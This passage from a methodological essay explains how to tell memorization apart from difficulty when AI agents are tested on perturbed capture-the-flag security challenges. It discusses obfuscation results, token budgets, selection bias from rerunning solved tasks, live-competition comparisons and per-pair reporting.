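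The method assumes that a single number describes a model's ability, which is often untrue in security. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026), in *CWE-bench*, gave eleven agents 250 tasks that required finding and repairing security flaws. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 67.1% of its attempts and GPT-6 Astra 64.2%, but Claude solved 33 tasks that GPT never did, and GPT solved 17 that Claude never did. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) describes an extension that gives every model and question a position in a shared space, so that a model can do better on nearby questions than its ability predicts. A model can also do better than its ability predicts on a challenge it has memorized.

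The two-parameter model adds a slope for each item. A steep slope means a small difference in ability greatly changes the chance of success. If obfuscation stops weak models but hardly slows strong ones, the perturbed version has a steeper slope than the original, and no single difficulty shift applies to all models. A three-parameter model also allows for guessing, which matters for multiple-choice tests but rarely for flags.

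Results on the two versions must also be independent once ability is taken into account. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out that they may not be, even though language models don't remember one question when they answer the next. Two versions of a cipher challenge need the same mathematics, so a model that knows that mathematics will tend to solve both. Resampling each original together with its modified version gives a more accurate estimate of the uncertainty.

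The method is also imprecise when few models are available. AIMS's *NYU CTF Bench*, a page from a Stanford laboratory, lists challenge-level results from 15 submissions. With one run from each of 15 models, the standard error of the difference between two difficulties is at least 0.73 under the Rasch model, well above the 0.49 in the example. Detecting a shift of 0.49 in a single pair would take about 260 models. Averaging over 40 pairs could reduce the standard error to about 0.12, so the method is better suited to measuring the average effect of a perturbation than to checking a single pair. If no model solves a version, the data show only that it's too hard for all of them. This happened with 20 of the 250 tasks in the *CWE-bench* test.

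Using many models doesn't remove the effect of memorization either. If all of them have memorized the original challenge, its estimated difficulty will be too low and the estimated difficulty shift too high. Xiao and Cheng acknowledge that their method can't detect contamination that affects every model equally. To estimate the shift, the evaluator needs results from models that haven't seen the original.

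### What Evolve-CTF did to solve rates

Honarvar and colleagues ran the most detailed test of perturbed CTF challenges, using their tool Evolve-CTF, which rewrites Python code without changing what it does. They chose 16 challenges that leading models could already solve, including *Dynastic*, and used 24 versions of each, counting the original. They ran each of 13 model configurations, based on nine models, five times on every version. Each run was limited to 200,000 tokens and three flag submissions. This produced 24,960 runs, or 1,040 for each type of change.

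The inserted code never affected the result. For example, some loops had conditions that were always false, but this was hard to recognize. The combined version used fewer insertions of each kind to keep its length close to that of a version with only one kind. The strongest change used PyObfuscator, a separate tool that renames everything, encrypts pieces of text and compresses the code.

| Version | Solve rate | 90% interval | Average tool calls per run |
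|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.0% | 96.7% to 99.3% | 4.5 |
| New names | 97.3% | 95.8% to 98.9% | 4.6 |
| Added comments | 97.0% | 95.1% to 98.9% | 4.7 |
| Redundant conditionals | 95.1% | 93.0% to 97.2% | 5.4 |
| Redundant functions | 94.3% | 91.9% to 96.8% | 5.6 |
| Redundant loops | 88.5% | 85.4% to 91.5% | 6.7 |
| All four insertions combined | 64.0% | 58.9% to 69.2% | 9.2 |
| PyObfuscator | 28.4% | 22.8% to 33.9% | About 7.5 |

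Every version had the same flaw, so preserving a program's behavior doesn't preserve its difficulty. The averages understate the effect of obfuscation because three of the 16 challenges only required running the supplied script, and models kept solving them however unreadable the code became. If models solved those three every time, their success rate on the other 13 fell from about 97% to 12%.

These figures don't separate difficulty from memorization. The challenges were old and public, so the models may have remembered some of them. To measure how much of the fall was due to memorization, an evaluator would also have to apply Evolve-CTF to challenges published after the models' training cutoffs.

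The renamed versions show how a ceiling can hide a shift. Honarvar and colleagues conclude that models cope very well with new names, since renaming alone cost less than a point. It cost more when the code was already harder:

| Code before renaming | Old names | New names | Loss in points | Loss in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.0% | 97.3% | 0.7 | 0.31 |
| Redundant loops | 88.5% | 81.2% | 7.3 | 0.58 |
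| All four insertions | 64.0% | 55.7% | 8.3 | 0.35 |

In log-odds, the loss on the original code is nearly as large as the loss on the code with all four insertions. These figures are rough because they are averages over unequal challenges and the intervals for the first row overlap. Even so, an evaluator who tested the new names only on easy challenges could wrongly conclude that they are harmless on hard ones.

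The scale also affects how we interpret the combined insertions. Honarvar and colleagues describe the combined effect as greater than the sum of its parts. This holds in percentage points, where the combined loss was 34 and the four separate losses add up to 17. In log-odds, however, the combined effect is smaller than the sum, since adding the separate losses predicts a solve rate of about 40% and the actual rate was 64%. The combination used fewer insertions of each kind, so neither comparison is exact.

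### Effort and budgets

A perturbation can make a model work harder before it makes the model fail. Redundant conditionals raised the average number of tool calls by about a fifth but lowered the solve rate by only 3 points. With all four insertions, total tool calls almost doubled, from 4,440 to 8,776. Models searched for keywords with a text-search command 1,786 times and then read the lines around the matches, whereas they had mostly printed whole files on the originals.

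The extra work eventually uses up the token budget. Honarvar and colleagues recorded that 97.9% of failures came from reaching the token limit and 1.1% from submitting three wrong flags. In one run on an obfuscated challenge, a DeepSeek model correctly identified the code as compressed, but its decompression script contained a syntax error. By the time it had a working script, too few tokens remained to finish. In another run on the same file, the same model wrote the script correctly and solved the challenge.

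A token limit can turn extra work into failure. Suppose a model needs 40,000, 80,000, 120,000, 150,000 and 190,000 tokens to solve five original challenges, and the perturbation adds 50% to each.

| Token limit | Originals solved | Perturbed versions solved |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 200,000 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| 300,000 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The same extra work lowers the score by 20 points, 40 points or not at all, depending on the token limit. If the post-cutoff challenges need fewer tokens than the public ones, the limit will affect them less, and the subtraction will overestimate the effect of memorization.

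A limit of 200,000 tokens is low by current standards. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that about 8% of its tasks were solved only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI has also found that agents need more tokens for tasks that would take a skilled person longer, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) therefore recommends reporting performance over a range of budgets.

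The evaluator can use one set of runs to measure success at several budgets. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) replays completed runs with lower limits and counts only the successes that would have occurred within those limits. This can't show what would have happened above the original limit, so that limit should be generous. Raising it doesn't always increase the success rate, though. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model reached a limit of 2.5 million tokens in 19% of its failed Cybench attempts, but a much larger budget hardly improved its success rate.

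Effort is most informative when the evaluator compares each model only with itself. In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026), token use on ten CTF challenges ranged from 8.8 million per run for one model to 58.1 million for another, and higher use didn't reliably mean better results. For each model, the evaluator can divide the tokens used on the perturbed version by the tokens used on the original. Runs that reach the limit are censored, like attempts by people who run out of time, so leaving them out would understate the effort the harder version takes. Tokens are a better measure than tool calls alone, since one call can print a single line or an entire file.

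### When models and people disagree

Challenges that are hard for people are usually hard for models too, but there are striking exceptions. In *Towards LLM-Resistant Software Protection*, Nishizaka, Fujiwara and colleagues tested AI agents on 24 reverse engineering challenges from 2025 competitions. They ran Claude Code and Codex CLI with and without a decompiler, a tool that turns a compiled program back into something like source code, and also ran ChatGPT-5.2 Pro. Each of these five setups had up to three attempts per challenge. The percentages below are out of the teams that solved at least one challenge in the competition, some of which may have used AI agents.

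| Challenge | Teams that solved it | AI setups that solved it |
|---|---|---|
| *what b01lers* | 24% | 5 of 5, in 4 to 26 minutes |
| *pipe-dream* (same competition) | 2.1% | 5 of 5, in 7 to 32 minutes |
| *labyrinth* (same competition) | 2.4% | 3 of 5, in 11 to 39 minutes |
| *1Zwasm* | 3.5% | None |

*pipe-dream* hides a well-known type of pipe puzzle inside a complicated program. Nishizaka and colleagues suggest that the agents recognized the puzzle from similar examples in their training data, while people had trouble seeing it in the code. *1Zwasm* uses a public program that runs WebAssembly, a standard low-level code format, but scrambles which number stands for which instruction. People could find the relevant part by consulting the public source code, but the agents worked from the compiled file and kept assuming the standard numbering.

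A perturbation could produce either kind of disagreement. Replacing a famous puzzle with a homemade one might hurt a model's performance far more than a person's, even if the model had never seen the challenge, because the model would lose the benefit of its general knowledge of puzzles. A change that defeats decompilers could slow down people who rely on them but barely affect models. For 20 of the 24 challenges, taking away the decompiler didn't change whether the agents succeeded. They solved three of the other four only without it.

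Misleading clues can also affect models strongly. One challenge used a cipher called XTEA but included constants that resembled those of other ciphers. In several runs, the model misidentified the cipher and kept trying to make the wrong one fit. The human experiments on obfuscated code described earlier test similar tricks, but an evaluator can't assume that these tricks hinder people and models equally.

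Some differences between how agents and humans perform come from the test environment. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, agents beat human teams on cryptography, but their solve rate was about 10 percentage points lower on reverse engineering. One agent tried to run a graphical program on a machine without a display, then spent its remaining budget trying to fix this instead of analyzing the code. Adding a graphical window to a challenge would make little difference to someone solving it at an ordinary computer.

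The memorization test depends on how hard the perturbation is for the model under test. If the model loses nothing on perturbed versions of comparable post-cutoff challenges, the evaluator has no reason to subtract anything from its drop on the public ones, even if people take 25% longer on the perturbed versions. If the model loses 12 points on the post-cutoff challenges, the evaluator has to subtract all 12, even if people need no extra time. The human times would then suggest that surface sensitivity caused most of that loss. The evaluator still needs human times to claim that the original and perturbed versions are equally hard, and they are the main safeguard when nobody can be sure which challenges a model has seen.

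## Interpreting a fall in solve rate

Few published tests include all these checks, so readers often have to interpret a fall in solve rate without knowing whether the two versions were equally hard. Two 2026 studies show how difficult that can be. One kept the same programs but gave the challenges new names or descriptions, and the other compared old challenges with entirely new ones.

### New names for the same programs

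Benkraouda and colleagues used their framework, Reveree, to test AI agents on 88 reverse engineering challenges, 27 from picoCTF and 61 from NYU CTF Bench. To look for memorization, they renamed the challenges or paraphrased the descriptions by hand, without changing the programs that the agents had to analyze. They ran this test on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5 and Codex, a coding model from the GPT-5 family. Each model attempted only challenges it had already solved, so its starting score was 100%. The table shows how many points each model lost.

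| Model | NYU, new name | NYU, new description | picoCTF, new name | picoCTF, new description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 4 | 0 |
| Codex | 18.8 | 12.5 | 5 | 5 |
| GPT-5 | 30.0 | 25.0 | 5 | 5 |

The paper doesn't give the counts, but the NYU percentages fit losses of 2 of 26 challenges for Opus 4.7, 3 and 2 of 16 for Codex, and 6 and 5 of 20 for GPT-5. Each picoCTF loss is about one challenge. These numbers are so small that even the largest fall, 6 of 20, has a 95% interval of 15% to 52%.

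In a second test, the models had to give each flag from the challenge description alone, without the files. Opus 4.7 produced 2 of the 27 picoCTF flags exactly (7.4%) and got at least four consecutive characters right in 25.9%. GPT-5 and Codex produced no complete picoCTF flags, but had partial matches for 25.9% and 18.5%. On the NYU challenges, no model produced a complete flag, and at most 3.3% of answers matched partially. Partial matches are weaker evidence, since a model might guess a word in the flag from the challenge's topic.

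The models recalled flags from picoCTF in the recall test, but new names and descriptions lowered their solve rates mainly on the NYU challenges. Solve rates on picoCTF may have fallen less because those challenges are easy enough to solve without memory, since Opus 4.7 solved 92.6% of them in the main test. The flag also stayed the same, so a model that recognized the program could still submit the flag it remembered. The small falls on picoCTF therefore don't rule out memorization. On the NYU challenges, the models may have remembered methods instead of flags, which the recall test wouldn't detect. The falls there may also be unrelated to memory.

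Reveree also measures how many of eight reverse engineering stages each run reaches. Its figures show losses of 3 to 12 points on picoCTF and 0 to 15 on the NYU challenges, averaging about 6 and 7 respectively, so this measure hardly distinguishes the two sets. Benkraouda and colleagues nevertheless describe the change as near zero on picoCTF and larger on NYU.

### Does the same program mean the same difficulty?

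Benkraouda and colleagues argue that their pairs match in difficulty because the agent works on the compiled program, which doesn't change, and the paraphrases keep the meaning of the descriptions. They contrast this with testing a model on newer challenges, where a difference in difficulty can look like contamination. Their argument is sound for the program itself, because the amount of code, the compiler settings and the obfuscation are identical.

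However, solvers also receive the title and description, which may contain hints. The title of *whataxor*, one of the NYU challenges in the study, suggests to a newcomer that the program uses XOR. Renaming it could remove that hint, while renaming *checker*, also in the study, would probably remove very little. *target_practice*, another challenge from NYU CTF Bench, runs whatever code is at the address the player enters. Its description, which Lee and colleagues reproduce, hints at this by telling players to aim carefully and saying that "This pwnie can JUMP!" A paraphrase could easily make that hint weaker or more obvious.

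The study didn't test whether newcomers do equally well with the old and new texts. Restoring any lost hints in neutral wording, as described earlier, would show how much of the fall came from losing them.

### Selecting challenges the model has already solved

The starting score of 100% is a bigger problem. A model solves some challenges only some of the time, so a set of earlier successes includes challenges it solved by luck. It will fail some of these on a second attempt even if nothing has changed.

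Suppose a model always solves ten challenges and solves another ten half the time. In its first run, it solves about 15, including all of the first ten. If it attempts those 15 again, it will solve the first ten and about half of the other five, or 12.5 on average. Its solve rate on these challenges falls from 100% to about 83%, even though none of them changed.

If p is the model's chance of solving each challenge, the expected score on the second run is approximately

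rerun rate = (mean of p²) / (mean of p)

The share of successes that would repeat in a second run is 100% only if the agent solves each challenge either always or never, and real agents are less consistent. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran agents ten times on each of the 500 software repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks per attempt, but it would solve only an estimated 15.5% five times out of five. If p is the agent's chance of solving a given task, these two figures imply that the mean of p² across tasks is at most 0.344^¾ × 0.155^¼ = 0.28. At most 0.28/0.344, or 82%, of its successes would therefore repeat in a second run. For a stronger agent, with figures of 63.5% and 49.1%, the limit is 94%.

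Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) observed this effect in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*. They ran five model configurations repeatedly on a set of professional tasks. Among tasks with unstable results, those that a model had originally passed scored lower on average in the new runs, and those it had originally failed tended to score higher. The average change over all tasks was close to zero. In public Terminal-Bench results, they found that 68 of 180 recorded passes came from tasks that the same model failed at least once in five runs.

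The Reveree study's own results give a rough idea of the size of this effect. Benkraouda and colleagues ran four models on the unchanged challenges, using four prompting strategies with each. Of the challenges that a model solved with at least one strategy, it solved 72% with all four and 10% with only one. We calculate from this that switching strategies lost about 8% to 10% of successes. Changing the names and descriptions lost about 8% to 11% of successes across both benchmarks. The comparison is approximate, because some strategies worked better than the default one and the strategy figures include a fourth model. Still, it suggests that ordinary variation could explain much of the overall fall.

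Retesting only earlier failures can also exaggerate improvement. Opus 4.7 solved 14% of 28 earlier failures with a larger budget, but it might have solved some of them on a second attempt with the old budget.

### Running the originals again

To find out how much of the fall comes from selection, the evaluator has to run the unchanged originals again. The Reveree study doesn't include this control. It acknowledges that every solve rate rests on a single attempt per challenge, and nowhere does it rerun unchanged challenges with unchanged settings. The control works as follows:

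1. Use the first run only to choose the challenges, then set its results aside.
2. Run the originals again alongside the perturbed versions, with the same settings and the same number of attempts. Mixing the order prevents a change in the model or server from affecting only one version.
3. Compare the perturbed versions with the new runs of the originals.

GPT-5 solved all 20 of its NYU challenges in their original form and 14 after renaming, a fall of 30 points. If it had solved 16 of the originals in a second run, the fall due to renaming would have been 10 points, and if it had solved all 20 again, it would have remained 30.

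An evaluator can also avoid the problem by keeping every challenge, including those the model failed. Chance failures then balance chance successes on average. This costs more because it adds runs on challenges the model never solves, where the solve rate can't fall.

Honarvar and colleagues avoided this kind of selection in their test of rewritten Python challenges. They used a separate group of older models to choose the challenges, then ran the tested models on both the originals and the variants. Changing names inside the code lowered the solve rate by less than a point. This result is compatible with the falls on the NYU challenges, because those challenges were harder and lost a different kind of information.

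The number of runs needed depends on the number of tasks and the size of the fall to be detected. In a typical configuration tested by Bjarnason and colleagues, the total score on 500 tasks had a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. On 20 similar tasks, the standard deviation would be about 1.5 × √(500/20) = 7.5 points, and detecting a 10-point fall with 80% power would take about nine runs of each version. This calculation covers only the variation between runs, so the result might not hold for other challenges.

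Some tests may need fewer runs. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* used three because variation was generally low in its pilot tests on CTF challenges. However, it gave credit for partial progress, and those scores can be similar for a run that finds the flag and one that narrowly misses it.

### Comparing old challenges with new ones

Lee and colleagues built CTFusion, which lets AI agents take part in live competitions, where the challenges are too new to be in the training data. All the agents share one team account, and CTFusion forwards only the first correct flag for each challenge, so that they barely affect the ranking. They tested three models with two agent programs, EnIGMA and D-CIPHER, at five competitions in July and August 2025, giving each model-agent pair up to three attempts per challenge. They then ran the same pairs on 180 older challenges from NYU CTF Bench.

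| Model and agent | Live competitions | NYU CTF Bench | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, EnIGMA | 9.7% | 19.4% | 2.0 |
| GPT-4.1, D-CIPHER | 5.1% | 14.4% | 2.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, EnIGMA | 5.1% | 12.2% | 2.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, D-CIPHER | 5.1% | 10.6% | 2.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, EnIGMA | 6.8% | 17.2% | 2.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, D-CIPHER | 5.7% | 12.8% | 2.3 |

Before rounding, all six rates on the older set are more than double the live rates. This comparison avoids selection on earlier success, but the two sets contain different challenges, so the result depends on whether they were equally hard.

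Lee and colleagues judged difficulty by the weight CTFtime assigns to each competition. The average was 31.64 for the NYU competitions and 39.64 for the live ones. Lee and colleagues consider these broadly comparable, but the live competitions were somewhat harder by this measure, which would explain part of the gap.

These weights are a poor measure of difficulty, though. According to CTFtime's *Rating is counted per-year*, a competition's weight depends on its tasks and organization, the participating teams or public voting. On a CTFtime voting page, apparently for SekaiCTF 2025, several voters gave the maximum score of 82 because the challenges were hard or good, while two gave 30 and 35 after complaining about a challenge that nobody had shown to be solvable. The page gives a final weight of 79.25, but Lee and colleagues used 55.00 for that competition. Using 79.25 would raise the live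 average from 39.64 to 44.49.

The agents' results didn't follow the weights closely either. All six combinations earned a place in the ranking at UIUCTF, which had the highest weight of the five competitions (69.35), but two earned no place at CubeCTF, which had a weight of 24.71. UIUCTF had about twice as many challenges, which gave the agents more chances to solve one. A competition's weight also doesn't show how many of its challenges are easy.

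Lee and colleagues also looked for contamination by telling D-CIPHER not to use pretrained knowledge or direct information about the challenge. On the NYU challenges, the success rate with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 49 of 360 (13.6%) to 35 of 360 (9.7%). They attribute much of the fall to recalled solutions. But the instruction might also discourage a model from using ordinary security knowledge, and a model may not be able to ignore what it has memorized. Giving the same instruction on live challenges would have provided a control, because recalled solutions couldn't explain a fall there.

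Lee and colleagues reasonably call their analysis suggestive, because contamination and difficulty are so hard to separate here. The doubled rates show that scores on the old set don't predict scores on the live one, but memorization could account for a small or large share of the difference.

### What to do with an unequal pair

An evaluator who finds that a perturbed version is harder or easier than the original has four options. The choice should depend on what caused the difference and how much is known about its size, but never on how the tested model performed.

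**Repairing the pair** works best when the cause is known, such as a lost hint or a weak key. The evaluator then has to repeat the checks and the model's runs, as after closing a shortcut. Some oddities don't need repair. When Lee and colleagues reviewed NYU CTF Bench, they left five challenges alone because features such as fake flags and hidden files seemed intentional. If the original has a fake flag, the perturbed version should have one too.

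**The rule for dropping a pair should be fixed beforehand.** It might exclude any pair whose reference solution still fails after repair, or where people still take more than 1.5 times as long on one version as on the other after two repairs. Honarvar and colleagues dropped challenges with intentional syntax errors or without a usable reference solution, and neither reason depends on the tested models' scores. Sediqin and colleagues excluded the same 11 tasks for every model in several analyses because they couldn't rerun those tasks' graders offline.

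Dropping pairs after seeing the results can change the conclusion. In the earlier example, the model solved 32 of 40 originals and 24 of 40 perturbed versions, a fall of 20 points. Suppose the evaluator reviews the pairs where the model solved only the original and drops four that seem unfair. The scores become 28 of 36 and 24 of 36, and the fall shrinks to 11 points. Those four perturbed versions may have been too hard, but the evaluator looked for faults only where the model had failed.

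The evaluator can keep the pair and subtract the shift in difficulty from the fall in solve rate, estimating the shift, for example, from post-cutoff challenges as in the previous section. This works better for the average of a set of pairs than for a single pair, because with 25 attempts at each version, the standard error of one pair's shift can be as large as 14 percentage points.

If the evaluator can't repair the unequal pairs or measure the shift, the report can give the range of results those pairs allow. Sediqin and colleagues did this when checking whether agents had actually computed their answers. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, 25 of 97 runs failed the check and another 28 had no verdict. The true failure rate therefore lies between 25.8%, if none of the 28 would have failed, and 54.6%, if all would have.

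The same method works for a memorization test. Suppose six of the 40 pairs are unequal in an unknown direction, and the results are:

| | Originals solved | Perturbed versions solved |
|---|---|---|
| 34 equal pairs | 27 | 21 |
| 6 unequal pairs | 5 | 3 |
| All 40 pairs | 32 | 24 |

If the six unequal versions were replaced with fair ones, the model might solve anywhere from none to all six. Its total would then be between 21 and 27, which is 5 to 11 challenges below 32, a fall of 12.5 to 27.5 percentage points. If the evaluator knows that all six perturbed versions are too hard, the model should solve at least three of the fair ones, and the range narrows to 12.5 to 20 percentage points. Chance adds uncertainty to both ranges.

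### A record for each pair

Readers can judge a fall for themselves if the evaluator publishes a short record of each pair. The example below, for *Dynastic*, uses invented results and 90% intervals.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Versions | Original and perturbed version 2, with a digital fingerprint of each set of files |
| What changed | Shifts of 3i + 5 instead of i, a new flag of the same length, a new title and story |
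| Memory it should defeat | The old flag, the decryption script and recognition by name |
| Comparison on paper | Same steps with a different formula; no network access, so no online decoder for either version |
| Reference solution | Works on both versions after one edit; the grader rejects the old flag and the old script's output |
| Shortcuts and hints | Four testers found no shortcuts; a neutral hint replaces the Roman emperor |
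| People | 20 matched pairs took 1.15 times as long on the perturbed version (0.91 to 1.45), within the preset margin of 0.67 to 1.5 |
| Model with training data from before 2024 | Solved the original in 14 of 25 runs and the perturbed version in 13, a shift of 4 points (−19 to +27) |
| First run of the tested model | Solved the original; used only to select the challenge |
| New runs of the tested model | Solved the original in 23 of 25 runs and the perturbed version in 18, a fall of 20 points (3 to 37) |
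| Routes | Every success used the intended route |
| Fall after subtracting the older model's shift | 16 points (−13 to +45) |
| Decision | Keep the pair under the rule fixed before testing |
| Interpretation | Inconclusive on its own; include it in the average for the set |

The tested model did noticeably worse on the perturbed version, and people found the two versions similar enough in difficulty to meet the margin. But the older model's results are too imprecise to rule out a change in difficulty as large as the fall in the tested model's solve rate. Readers could not see this from the 23 and 18 successes alone.

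The evaluator also needs to record the pairs it drops, so that readers can check whether the rule was followed. Lee and colleagues published a list of the 26 NYU challenges in which they found problems, with each challenge's category, the type of problem and whether they could rebuild it.

The evaluator should withhold the perturbed files, flags and exact changes while the versions are in use, since future models could learn them from a public record. Others can later use the fingerprints to confirm that the released files are the ones the evaluator tested.
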